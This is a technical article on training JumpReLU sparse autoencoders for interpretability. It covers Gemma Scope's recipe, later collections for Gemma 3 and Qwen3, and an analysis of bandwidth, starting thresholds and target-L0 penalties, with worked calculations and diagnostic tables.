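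Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU because it offered a small gain and was convenient. Human raters found the latents of the three designs about equally interpretable, so the choice is not evidence that JumpReLU latents match the model's real features better.

The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions of each at different sparsity levels. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites: the attention heads' outputs, the output of the feed-forward sub-layer (the MLP), and the residual stream. Three layers of the 27B model also have residual-stream SAEs. Each training step used 4,096 tokens. SAEs with 16,400 latents trained on 4 billion tokens (about one million steps), those with a million latents on 16 billion (about four million steps), and all others on 8 billion (about two million steps). The project used more than 20% of the computation that went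 into training GPT-3.

### Preparing the activations

Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data and saved the activations to disk. They shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would improve results little, but didn't check. They discarded the activations for padding tokens and for the tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

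For its SAEs trained on a chat model, Gemma Scope also discarded the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because these have much larger norms and are identical in every document. Very large norms would inflate the unit normalisation constant C, the square root of the site's mean squared norm. Suppose one token in 1,024 had a norm 100 times that of the rest. It would raise the mean squared norm about elevenfold, so after normalisation the ordinary activations would have a mean squared norm of about 0.09 instead of 1. The same λ would then be eleven times as strict for them.

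Saving 8 billion activations from a single site in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 TiB. The team estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than running the language model over the text again. Storage therefore suits a group that retrains often. A project that has little disk space, or has already fixed its settings, is better off generating activations during training.

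### Setting up the SAE

The decoder's columns start as random vectors of length one. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, so each latent's initial pre-activation is the projection of the activation onto that latent's direction. The two matrices then change independently during training. Both biases start at zero, and every threshold starts at 0.001, the same value as the bandwidth.

During training, the encoder receives x − b_dec rather than x, where b_dec is the decoder's bias vector, so the latents only have to account for what b_dec leaves out. The JumpReLU paper reports that this subtraction either made no difference or helped slightly, depending on the site.

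Both the transposed initialization and the subtraction depend on the input and output being the same kind of vector. Lieberum and colleagues left out both when training transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, but kept the rest of the recipe.

Before each update, the code removes the part of the gradient that points along each decoder column. That part could only change the column's length, and it would otherwise enter the optimiser's running averages. After the update, the code rescales each column to length one. Unlike an L1 penalty, an L0 penalty doesn't need this unit-length constraint. The designers later found that dropping it left the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction unchanged, though they hadn't fully explored the consequences.

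The constraint is still useful because it puts θ and ε on the same scale for every latent. If a latent's outputs doubled and its decoder vector halved in length, the reconstruction would stay the same. But its threshold would have to double, and a window of fixed width would contain only about half as many tokens.

The SAE starts out far from sparse. A random direction of length one has a projection of typical size 1/√n onto an activation of length one. For n = 3,500, roughly the width of Gemma 2 9B, that is 0.017. Almost half of all projections are above the starting threshold of 0.001, so an SAE with 16,384 latents starts with an L0 of about 7,800. To reach an L0 of 50, training has to remove over 99% of these firings. The combined output of so many latents overshoots the activation, so the initial squared error is about four times that of an all-zero output. With 131,072 latents, it is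 more than 300 times. A huge loss in the first steps is therefore not a sign of a bug.

### The optimiser and the two warm-ups

All Gemma Scope runs used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 7×10⁻⁵ and batches of 4,096 tokens. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, and β2, here 0.999, controls how slowly older gradients fade from the estimate. Adam can also apply momentum, which averages the gradient itself over recent steps, but these runs turned it off by setting β1 to zero.

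The DeepMind team tried both momentum and larger batches to deal with noisy gradients, but neither helped much when the number of tokens was held constant. The team also tried substitute gradients for the SAE's other parameters, but using them only for the thresholds worked better. They reported these results in replies to comments on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post that announced the design.

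Two quantities rise gradually at the start:

- The learning rate goes from a tenth of its final value to the full value over 1,000 steps, along a cosine curve. This keeps the updates small while the SAE corrects its initial overshoot.
- λ goes from zero to its final value in a straight line over 10,000 steps, or 41 million tokens. This gives the dictionary some time to learn to reconstruct before every firing carries its full price.

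Adam weakens the effect of the warm-up of λ. Once the penalty dominates a threshold's gradient, doubling λ doubles both the gradient and the estimate of its size that Adam divides by, so the step stays about the same. λ therefore affects where a threshold settles much more than how fast it gets there.

One training step for an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

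### Sweeping λ

The final L0 cannot be predicted from λ alone, because it also depends on how well the dictionary explains the activations. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained several SAEs at each site, varying only λ, and plotted delta LM loss against L0. They measured both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. Because the activations were already on disk, training an SAE with another value of λ did not require running the language model again.

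In the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, λ = 6×10⁻⁴ gave an L0 of about 50. The penalty was therefore about 0.03 per token, or 3% of the activations' mean squared norm. A λ of this order is a reasonable first try at a similar site, provided the activations are scaled to unit mean squared norm.

### Folding the scale into the weights

A trained SAE expects activations divided by C, which would be a nuisance for users. Lieberum and colleagues remove this requirement, along with the subtraction of b_dec, by changing the parameters once after training:

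b′_enc = C·b_enc − C·W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C·b_dec

θ′ = C·θ

The two weight matrices don't change. With the new bias, a raw activation produces exactly C times the old pre-activation. Since the threshold is also C times as large, the same latents fire, with outputs C times as large. The decoder then returns a reconstruction on the raw scale.

The released thresholds are therefore on the scale of the raw activations at their site. The table shows the threshold and the training settings before and after rescaling, using C = 50 as an example. The training value of θ is √λ, where the threshold settles in the idealised case.

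| Quantity | Scale factor | During training | On raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold θ | C | 0.0245 | 1.2 |
| Bandwidth ε | C | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | C² | 0.0006 | 1.5 |
| L0 | none | 50 | 50 |

At a site where C is 500, the same threshold would appear in the file as 12. Comparing released thresholds between layers is not very informative until one divides each by the C for its site, which one can estimate as the root mean squared norm of ordinary tokens there.

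The same point matters when training a released SAE further. On raw activations, a bandwidth of 0.001 would be 50 times too narrow in this example, and a λ of 0.0006 would be 2,500 times too weak. It's safer to undo the folding first by dividing θ′ and b′_dec by C and then setting b_enc to b′_enc/C + W_enc b_dec.

### Mistakes that don't stop the code

The 2024 JumpReLU paper includes pseudocode, and one line of it doesn't match the paper's own mathematics. The code calculates L0 by applying the step function to the latents' outputs, after the threshold has already acted on them. It should use the pre-activations. The text beside the code describes the correct version, in which the pre-activations pass through a ReLU and then go to both JumpReLU and the step function:

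z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

f = JumpReLU(z), with threshold θ

L0 = Σ H(z − θ), and not Σ H(f − θ)

Computing L0 from z or from the latent's output f gives the same count in the forward pass but different gradients in the backward pass. With the f version, when z is just below θ, f is zero, which is normally far outside the window around θ. The token then contributes to the reconstruction gradient but not to the sparsity gradient. Because only the upper half of the window contributes to the sparsity gradient, that gradient is about half as large as it should be.

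In the previous section's worked batch, the token at 0.09 would contribute +0.018 instead of +0.010, and the threshold's gradient would be 0.05 instead of 0.01. In the idealised case, the threshold would settle at √(λ/2) ≈ 0.063 instead of √λ ≈ 0.089.

The revised pseudocode corrects other errors but still contains this line. It is unclear whether the training code did the same, since pseudocode is only a sketch. SAEs trained this way still work, because halving the sparsity gradient has on average the same effect as halving λ, and a sweep over λ compensates for this. But two implementations can need values of λ that differ by a factor of two to reach the same L0, so it is better to match runs by L0 than by λ.

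To check which version a codebase uses, you can give one latent a pre-activation slightly below its threshold, inside the window, and differentiate the L0 term alone with respect to θ. For one token the result should be −λ/ε. If it is zero, the code uses the outputs. The test is worth running on SAELens, the open-source library that Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* documents, because the manual lists the options for DeepMind's loss but doesn't show how the code calculates L0. The same test applies to the notebook for training JumpReLU SAEs in JAX and PyTorch, which is linked from Google DeepMind's release page, *Gemma Scope 2*.

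The recipe trains the logarithm of each threshold θ, as does Anthropic's setup, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. This limits how fast thresholds move. With a steady gradient, Adam changes log θ by about the learning rate per step, which changes θ by about 0.007%. At that rate, a threshold takes about 46,000 steps, or 190 million tokens, to grow by a factor of 24.5 from 0.001 to 0.0245. Training θ directly at the same learning rate would produce the same increase in about 340 steps. A reimplementation that trains θ directly therefore follows a different recipe, even if every listed setting matches.

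Those 46,000 steps are an optimistic estimate, because a latent that fires less often has fewer tokens in its window, so its threshold moves more slowly. A pilot run of 100 million tokens would raise a threshold only about 5.5-fold, and the L0 it reached would be a poor guide to the final L0. Decode Research likewise advises training on at least 2 billion tokens with DeepMind's loss. It also calls JumpReLU potentially better than BatchTopK but harder to train. According to a practitioner's post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners use BatchTopK for that reason.

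The recipe first applies a ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero. At the recipe's starting values, the window around the threshold θ runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so these zeros fall outside it. If a reimplementation started θ below half the bandwidth, the window would contain all of these zeros from the first step.

Bandwidths, thresholds and sparsity coefficients depend on how the activations are scaled, so values from different setups can't be compared directly. SAELens's example for DeepMind's loss sets both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 0.01, ten times DeepMind's value. But it also turns on a normalisation option that the manual recommends for matching Anthropic's setup. Anthropic scales activations with n entries to a mean norm of √n, while DeepMind's scale uses 1. If the option does the same as Anthropic, the scale factor is 32 for the example's activations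 of 1,024 entries. On DeepMind's scale, the bandwidth is then about 0.0003, which is narrower than Gemma Scope's. The sparsity coefficient of 5 is divided by 32² and becomes about 0.005, roughly eight times the 6×10⁻⁴ that gave an L0 of 50 at layer 20.

**Low precision.** Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision and found that running the finished SAEs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, made a negligible difference. However, Decode Research reports that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16. A threshold stored as its logarithm in that format would stay at its starting value of log 0.001, about −6.9, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers there are 0.03 apart and an update of 0.00007 would be rounded away.

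### What later collections kept

In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models at all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. McDougall and colleagues kept the SAE initialisation, decoder constraint, optimiser and bandwidth from the original Gemma Scope. A third collection, for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, appeared in 2026 and departs further from the original settings.

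| Setting | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen3 collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth ε | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Starting θ | 0.001 | 0.001 | not stated |
| Learning rate | 7×10⁻⁵ | 7×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Adam's β1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Batch, in tokens | 4,096 | 4,096 | 20,480 |
| λ warm-up, in steps | 10,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| λ warm-up, in tokens | 41 million | 205 million | 41 million |
| Sparsity penalty | λ per active latent | quadratic, around a target L0 | target L0 |

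Gemma Scope 2 pairs its longer warm-up with a new sparsity penalty, which grows with the square of the distance between L0 and a target value. Without a warm-up, this penalty would be enormous at the start, when thousands of latents fire. The warm-up also lasts about as long as the 46,000 steps estimated above, so the thresholds can rise along with λ instead of lagging far behind it. McDougall and colleagues also added a second penalty on latents that fire frequently.

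They also changed the reconstruction loss to a Matryoshka loss, named after the nested Russian dolls. This loss trains the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. It is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover. Decode Research warns that very narrow inner groups cause another distortion, called feature hedging.

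The nested losses alter the threshold gradient. If the groups have equal weight and the sparsity penalty counts each latent once, the gradient becomes

∂E[L]/∂θ = (Σ_k E[I_k | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

where k runs over the groups that contain the latent, and I_k is the error it removes from group k's reconstruction. With three groups, a latent in the innermost one can earn credit three times for a single firing and pays λ once. Its threshold should therefore settle lower than that of a similar latent in the outermost group. McDougall and colleagues did find that earlier latents fired more often in SAEs for the 1B model, though not in strict order. They had expected this simply because earlier latents matter more for reconstruction.

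For the chat models, Gemma Scope 2 fine-tuned the finished base-model SAEs on conversations, with user prompts from public datasets and responses generated by Gemma. The first Gemma Scope had supported this approach by showing that, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, base-model SAEs raised the language-model loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes models that span several layers. McDougall and colleagues typically trained these with BatchTopK, because a fixed number of active latents allows faster code, and then converted them to JumpReLU. A released model with a JumpReLU activation may therefore have thresholds that weren't learned by gradient descent.

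*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the Alibaba paper on the Qwen3 collection, justifies its choice of JumpReLU by citing the slight advantage DeepMind reported over Gated and TopK SAEs and Gemma Scope's performance in practice. The Alibaba researchers ran no comparison of their own, so their work shows that another group could use the design on another family of models, but it is not further evidence that JumpReLU is better. Two of the other collections the paper lists, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, use TopK.

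Their SAEs have 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens of public educational text, using 14 GPUs. The two smaller models (1.7B and 4B parameters) have SAEs at every layer and at the same three types of site. The 8B model has them only for the first nine layers of the residual stream. Their λ of 1.0 multiplies a penalty for missing a target L0, so it isn't comparable to Gemma Scope's λ, which is the penalty per active latent.

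The same settings didn't work equally well at all these sites. In the 1.7B model, the 65,000-latent SAE for the attention output of layer 2 explained relatively little variance at both target L0s, 80 and 160. In the 4B model, the SAEs for the MLP outputs of the middle layers did notably worse than those elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the activations there are harder to break into sparse parts. They used the same bandwidth and learning rate everywhere, so poorly matched settings could also be the cause. A sweep at one of the weak sites would help distinguish the two explanations.

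## Choosing the bandwidth and the starting threshold

A sweep at one of the weak Qwen3 sites would have to cover the bandwidth ε and the value at which every threshold θ starts, two settings that TopK and Gated SAEs don't have. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind used 0.001 for both, but they list having to choose these values as one of the design's limitations.

### Too wide and too narrow

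Lieberum and colleagues report that when ε is too large, the gradient estimates are steady but biased, and the SAE ends up sparse enough but reconstructs less accurately than it could. When ε is too small, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train, and the SAE stays dense. After sweeps at several layers and sites, they chose ε = 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared norm of one.

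Readers can't tell from this how much the choice of ε matters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also swept ε and chose 0.001, which they found to work for models from a single layer up to Gemma 2 9B. But neither paper plots results against ε or gives the range of values tried, and nobody else seems to have published such a plot. So 0.001 works on the unit scale, but how much worse 0.0003 or 0.01 would be is an open question that can be partly answered from the formula for the gradient.

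### How noisy the gradient is

At DeepMind's batch size and bandwidth, a latent with a pre-activation density of 0.5 at its threshold has about two tokens in its window per batch. That density is high for a trained latent. A latent would have it if its pre-activations were positive on a quarter of all tokens and spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Even at that density, about 13% of batches would have no token in the latent's window.

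Two tokens are too few to estimate the gradient reliably. Suppose the threshold is 10% above its ideal value, √λ, and the rest of the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly. Tokens just below the threshold then contribute +1.42λ to the gradient, and tokens just above it contribute −λ. The average is 0.21λ, which has the correct sign to lower the threshold, but the standard deviation is 1.21λ. It takes about 130 tokens for the average to be two standard errors above zero. That is about 65 batches for this latent and about 1,600 for one with a density of 0.02.

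Training runs of one to four million steps are long enough for that. The designers also suspect that the penalty matters mainly for latents that fire often, perhaps several times in a batch, and these have the most tokens near their thresholds.

### How far a wide window moves the threshold

Widening the window brings in more tokens, but they lie further from θ, and their average I (the squared error that a borderline firing removes) differs from the value at θ itself. The size of this bias is easy to work out in the ideal case, although neither DeepMind paper does so. A token below the threshold has I = 2θz, where z is its pre-activation, and a token above it has I = 0. If the density is even across the window, the average is

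θ² − θε/4

instead of θ². The worked batch, with θ = 0.10 and ε = 0.04, gave exactly this value, 0.009. The threshold comes to rest where the average equals λ, which is at

θ = ε/8 + √(λ + ε²/64)

or roughly √λ + ε/8. The table applies this to λ = 0.0006, for which √λ is 0.0245, and to a density of 0.5.

| ε | Tokens in the window per batch | Resting threshold | Shift from √λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0245 | +0.05% |
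| 0.001 | 2 | 0.0246 | +0.5% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.0258 | +5% |
| 0.03 | 61 | 0.0285 | +16% |
| 0.1 | 205 | about 0.05 | about +100% |

The last row differs because ε exceeds √(8λ), which is about 0.07 here. Above that value, the window around the resting threshold would reach down to zero, and the ReLU in DeepMind's code keeps the threshold at about ε/2.

An upward shift in the thresholds doesn't by itself hurt reconstruction at a given L0. If every threshold rose by 5%, the effect would be much like that of a slightly larger λ, and lowering λ would undo it. Lieberum and colleagues don't say whether their wide-window SAEs were worse at the same L0 or only sparser, so a lower λ might have recovered part of the lost fidelity.

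The damage that λ can't undo probably comes from latents shifting by different amounts. Real densities are seldom even across the window. If the density changes at a relative rate s as the pre-activation increases (that is, s = p′/p at θ), the shift becomes approximately

(ε/8)(1 + sθ)

The shift is downward when the density falls steeply enough that sθ is below −1, as it does more than one standard deviation from the mean of a normal distribution centered at zero. A wide window can therefore leave the threshold too high for some latents and too low for others, and no single λ corrects both. With ε = 0.001, both errors are usually tiny.

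### Why such a narrow window can work

Statisticians choose a bandwidth by balancing squared bias against variance. For the threshold gradient in the ideal case, with an even density, the best bandwidth for a single batch of N tokens is

ε = 2 · (λ / (N · p(θ)))^(1/3)

With λ = 0.0006 and 4,096 tokens, this gives a bandwidth of 0.013 at a density of 0.5 and 0.039 at a density of 0.02. DeepMind's bandwidth is 13 to 39 times narrower.

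The formula applies to a single batch's estimate, but a threshold moves in thousands of small steps during training. The noise partly cancels over those steps, while the bias doesn't because it is the same in every batch. Averaging over k batches has the same effect as multiplying N by k. At a density of 0.5, the formula gives 0.001 as the best bandwidth when k is about 2,400. At DeepMind's learning rate, a steady gradient would change a threshold by only about 18% in 2,400 steps, so averaging over that many batches is plausible. This result is consistent with the swept value but doesn't prove that 0.001 is optimal.

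Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth ε without a sweep by borrowing automatic methods from kernel density estimation. Such a method would choose far too large a bandwidth if it treated the batch as its sample, because training effectively averages over many more tokens than one batch contains. That number of tokens falls when the learning rate rises, so a run with a higher learning rate may need a larger bandwidth.

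The DeepMind team also suspects that one bandwidth for all latents is too narrow for some and too wide for others. They haven't tried giving each latent its own bandwidth, since they would need a reliable way to adapt it during training. The formula suggests the benefit might be modest, because the best width depends on the cube root of the density. A latent with a thousandth of another's density needs a window only ten times as wide.

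### Kernels, batches and momentum

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether other window shapes, or kernels, give a better estimate from the same tokens. A triangle, a Gaussian and the Epanechnikov kernel, which is an upside-down parabola, showed no obvious benefit over the rectangle. These test runs lasted 2 billion tokens, a quarter of the length of the main runs.

The gradient formula explains why there was so little to gain from a smoother kernel. For any symmetric kernel, the bias in the ideal case is proportional to the kernel's average distance from its centre, and the variance is proportional to the area under the squared kernel. With widths set to give equal bias, the three smoother kernels have 10% to 11% less variance than the rectangle. Keeping the rectangle and making the batch about 12% larger would reduce the variance by the same amount.

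The kernel comparison may also be the closest thing to a published sweep over ε. At the same nominal bandwidth, a Gaussian kernel's weight lies, on average, about 3.2 times as far from the threshold as a rectangular kernel's. The appendix doesn't state whether all four kernels used a bandwidth of 0.001, but if they did, a window effectively three times as wide did no visible harm.

Larger batches helped the DeepMind team little because, with the number of tokens fixed, a batch eight times as large means an eighth as many steps, so the run as a whole averages over the same tokens. Momentum helped little because, at Adam's usual β1 = 0.9, it averages over only about the last ten batches. For a latent with a density of 0.5, those batches put about 20 tokens in the window, but detecting a 10% error takes 130. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got slightly better results with β1 below 0.9.

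### Slow starts

Even with a suitable bandwidth, a run can look broken for a long time. David Chanin, a researcher at University College London and Decode Research, reported in 2025 that when he trains with DeepMind's method, L0 hardly drops for about the first billion tokens, and raising the sparsity coefficient seems to have no effect during that time. He also never got the method to work on a toy model.

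The thresholds rise slowly, which explains part of this. At DeepMind's learning rate, θ takes at least 49,000 steps, or 200 million tokens, to go from 0.001 to 0.03. Because θ grows exponentially, it stays too low to switch off many latents for most of that time.

The table shows the estimated effect on an SAE with 16,384 latents and activations of about 3,500 entries. The estimates assume that every threshold rises at full speed from the first step and that the encoder directions remain random, which gives the pre-activations a standard deviation of 0.017.

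| Tokens | θ | Estimated L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 7,800 |
| 50 million | 0.0024 | 7,300 |
| 100 million | 0.0055 | 6,100 |
| 150 million | 0.0130 | 3,600 |
| 200 million | 0.0305 | 600 |

Halfway through the climb, L0 has fallen by only about a fifth. With Adam, a larger λ doesn't speed up the climb, so someone who stopped the run at 100 million tokens and doubled λ would see no difference and might reasonably conclude that the penalty was disconnected.

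Infrequent gradients could account for the large gap between 200 million tokens and a billion. If a threshold's gradient is non-zero in a share q of steps, Adam's running average of squared gradients includes the zeros from the other steps. Each non-zero step is then 1/√q times as large, and the average speed is √q times the maximum. At q = 1%, the climb takes ten times as long, or about 2 billion tokens. A latent gets a gradient in about 1% of steps if its pre-activation is positive on one token in a thousand, with the positive values spread evenly between 0 and 0.4.

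This estimate gives only the order of magnitude and doesn't establish the cause. At the start, when the encoder directions are random, nearly 100 tokens per batch fall in each window, so a shortage of tokens can slow only the later part of the climb. Latents as rare as the one in the example add almost nothing to L0, so they can't by themselves keep it in the thousands. Another possible cause is the unpenalised encoder, which can push pre-activations up, with the thresholds rising behind them. Logging the thresholds and the typical pre-activations together would help distinguish the two causes.

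A slow start uses more tokens when batches are larger. The Qwen3 SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* used a learning rate nearly three times DeepMind's but batches five times as large. If their thresholds started at 0.001, the same climb would take at least 17,000 steps, or 350 million tokens. A separate, higher learning rate for log θ would shorten the climb but average the noise over fewer batches.

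If training starts from a finished SAE, the thresholds don't have to climb from a low initial value. McDougall and colleagues report that initializing their chat-model SAEs from the base-model ones sped up convergence and made the sparsity level more stable.

Thresholds can also adjust too slowly when something else shifts the pre-activations. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained towards an L0 of 256 with random noise added to the pre-activations. L0 ended at 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, and exceeded the target by 30% at another. The paper's explanation is that the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the sparsity loss could lower the thresholds. Ordinary SAE training doesn't add this noise, but the result is a reason to measure the L0 a run reaches even when the loss contains a target.

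### Published settings on one scale

Published bandwidths range from 0.001 to 2, mostly because the activations differ in scale. Dividing the bandwidth ε and the threshold θ by the root mean squared norm of the activations the SAE receives puts both on a scale where that norm is 1.

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give Anthropic's bandwidth as 2, for activations with a mean norm of √n. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so √n is about 60, and the equivalent bandwidth for activations rescaled to a mean norm of 1 would be about 0.033. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, train SAEs on synthetic activations with known true features. The current version of the benchmark uses DeepMind's training procedure with ε and the starting θ both set to 1. The norms of the synthetic activations have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation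 of 5, so their root mean square is 28.4.

| | DeepMind | Anthropic, n = 3,584 | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε as published | 0.001 | 2 | 1 |
| Starting θ as published | 0.001 | 1.1 (log θ = 0.1) | 1 |
| Typical activation norm | 1 | 60 | 28.4 |
| ε on the unit scale | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Starting θ on the unit scale | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| ε divided by starting θ | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
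| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Batch size × ε (unit scale) | 4 | 1,100 | 36 |

DeepMind's bandwidth is still more than thirty times smaller than the other two. Multiplying the bottom row of the table by a latent's density gives the number of tokens in its window, so Anthropic's gradient estimates use about 270 times as many tokens per batch as DeepMind's. Anthropic also sends the sparsity gradient to every parameter, which changes the bandwidth's role, so the table doesn't show that DeepMind's threshold-only training would work with ε = 0.033. SynthSAEBench is better evidence that a wide window can work with DeepMind's procedure, although only on synthetic data.

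The conversion is exact only if decoder vectors have length one. Anthropic lets their lengths vary, and its random initialisation gives them a length of about 0.58. Anthropic's window is therefore nearer 0.019 at the start of training, when measured by its effect on the reconstruction.

Anthropic's starting threshold is easy to misread because Conerly and colleagues define t as the logarithm of the threshold and start t at 0.1, which makes the threshold θ about 1.1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the starting threshold itself to be 0.1. With θ = 1.1, the window runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 and stays just above zero, while with θ = 0.1 it runs from −0.9 to 1.1. Starting at θ ≈ 1.1 follows the printed formulas and gives a more sensible window, but a library's "Anthropic" defaults may use either value, so they are worth checking.

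The ratio of ε to θ does not depend on scale, so it is useful when a source gives no normalisation. When the ratio is above 2, the window includes zero. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lists a bandwidth of 1.0 and a starting threshold of e⁻³·⁵, about 0.03, for its baseline JumpReLU transcoder. The ratio is 33, so the window initially reaches far below zero. The code is worth checking before treating the baseline as well tuned, because if it applies a ReLU first, the resulting zeros will push the thresholds up.

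Users of SAE libraries have to match the bandwidth and starting threshold to the activation scale themselves. In Overcomplete, the JumpReLU class has a default bandwidth of 0.001 and an option to change the kernel, according to the Kempner Institute's documentation. For raw activations with a typical norm of 50, that default is equivalent to only 0.00002 on the unit scale. With a pre-activation density of 0.5 near the threshold and a batch of 4,096, a token would then fall in a latent's window about once in 25 batches. SAELens has separate options for the bandwidth, starting threshold and normalisation, according to Decode Research, so someone who changes the normalisation should also rescale the other two.

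### Where to start the thresholds

The starting threshold should be above ε/2, as DeepMind's is, so that the window excludes zero. With a start much higher than DeepMind's 0.001, the threshold has less far to rise during training. Starting at 0.01 saves at least 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens, at DeepMind's learning rate.

The starting threshold also has an upper limit, because in threshold-only training a latent that never fires and has no pre-activations near its threshold gets no gradient. If untrained pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.017 for Gemma 2 9B, a threshold of 0.03 would let each latent fire on about 4% of tokens, which is plenty. At 0.07, each latent would fire less than once in ten batches of 4,096 tokens on average, and many might never start learning. By this arithmetic, a starting threshold between ε/2 and about 2/√n looks safe, but nobody has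 published a comparison of starting thresholds for DeepMind's method on a language model.

The SynthSAEBench settings fit this range. The synthetic activations have 768 entries, so untrained pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 1, which is also the starting threshold. The features typically fire at strengths of 4 to 5. The initial window, from 0.5 to 1.5, contains mostly interference from other features and lies below nearly all genuine firings.

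Anthropic ensures an early gradient differently. It sets each latent's encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token, and it starts with very small encoder rows. With 131,072 latents and 3,584 entries per encoder row, pre-activations start with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the bias puts them just below the threshold. The window extends a full unit on either side of the threshold, so practically every token starts inside every latent's window. At DeepMind's settings, only about one token in forty starts inside a given latent's window.

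The only direct evidence on the starting threshold comes from an earlier version of SynthSAEBench, which used Anthropic's procedure. With the default starting threshold of 0.1 and decoder directions of length 0.1, about 200 of the 4,096 latents were dead. The same defaults gave a similar number on GPT-2 small, so the problem wasn't limited to synthetic data. Raising both values to 0.5 greatly reduced the number of dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit much of the improvement to the threshold, and conclude that JumpReLU SAEs are very sensitive to initial conditions, though they don't know why. Dead latents therefore don't always mean that the thresholds started too high.

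### Diagnosing a run

L0 alone doesn't show whether a run is slow or stuck, but the median of log θ and the number of tokens that land in each latent's window per batch do. The first two remedies in the table are based on the symptoms that Lieberum and colleagues reported, and the others mostly on the calculations above.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| L0 stays high and log θ barely moves | Window too narrow, often because the activations aren't normalised | Check the activation norm, then widen ε |
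| L0 is low enough, but reconstruction is worse than in a comparable SAE at the same L0 | Window too wide | Narrow ε and sweep λ again |
| L0 stays high, but log θ rises steadily | Thresholds still climbing | Keep training, or restart with a higher θ |
| Doubling λ early in the run changes nothing | Adam cancels the size of the gradient | Compare values of λ only after log θ levels off |
| Many thresholds gather near ε/2 | Window includes the zeros that the ReLU produces | Narrow ε, or mask out negative pre-activations |
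| Many latents are dead from early on | Starting θ too far from typical pre-activations, or a poor initial decoder length | Compare θ with 1/√n, then vary θ and the decoder length separately |
| Settings from another codebase give a very different L0 | Different activation scale | Convert ε, θ and λ to the unit scale |

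## Setting how many latents fire

Once the thresholds train properly, the user still has to choose a target average L0. A TopK SAE takes this number as a setting, but reaching it with a JumpReLU SAE requires either several training runs or a different loss.

### Aiming at a target

The plain method is a sweep over λ, as in Gemma Scope, and every point costs a full run.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty with a target L0, T, built into it:

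λ(L0/T − 1)²

The slope of a penalty with respect to L0 is the price of one more firing. For the linear penalty the price is always λ. For the target penalty it is

(2λ/T)(L0/T − 1)

This is zero at the target, positive above it and negative below it, where an extra firing actually lowers the loss. At the target itself firing is free, and the weakest firings still remove some error, so training comes to rest slightly above T. If those borderline firings remove an average squared error of μ, the resting point is

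L0 = T + μT²/(2λ)

In the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a linear λ of 6×10⁻⁴ gave an L0 of about 50, so μ there is about 6×10⁻⁴. With T = 50 and λ = 1, the formula gives an L0 of 50.75. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used λ = 1 at this site, and their SAEs finished close to their targets, with about the same reconstruction at a given L0 as under the linear penalty. With λ = 0.1, L0 would settle nearer 57. Reusing the linear penalty's λ of 6×10⁻⁴ would leave the target with almost no effect, because even at twice the target L0, the penalty for each additional active latent would be 25 times too small.

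For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues print a different formula:

(2λ/T)(L0 − T)²

The factor 2/T makes the quadratic and linear penalties equal in size when L0 is twice the target T, since both are then 2λT. It may have been chosen for that reason, but the stated reason is that it makes their gradients roughly match at that point, which is wrong. The quadratic penalty's slope is 4λ(L0/T − 1), so at L0 = 2T it is 4λ, four times the linear slope. The slopes are equal at L0 = 1.25T, and matching them at 2T would take a factor of 1/(2T).

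| | Linear | 2024 target penalty | Gemma Scope 2, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | λL0 | λ(L0/T − 1)² | (2λ/T)(L0 − T)² |
| Price of one more firing | λ | (2λ/T)(L0/T − 1) | 4λ(L0/T − 1) |
| Price at L0 = T | λ | 0 | 0 |
| Price at L0 = 2T | λ | 2λ/T | 4λ |
| Size at L0 = 2T | 2λT | λ | 2λT |

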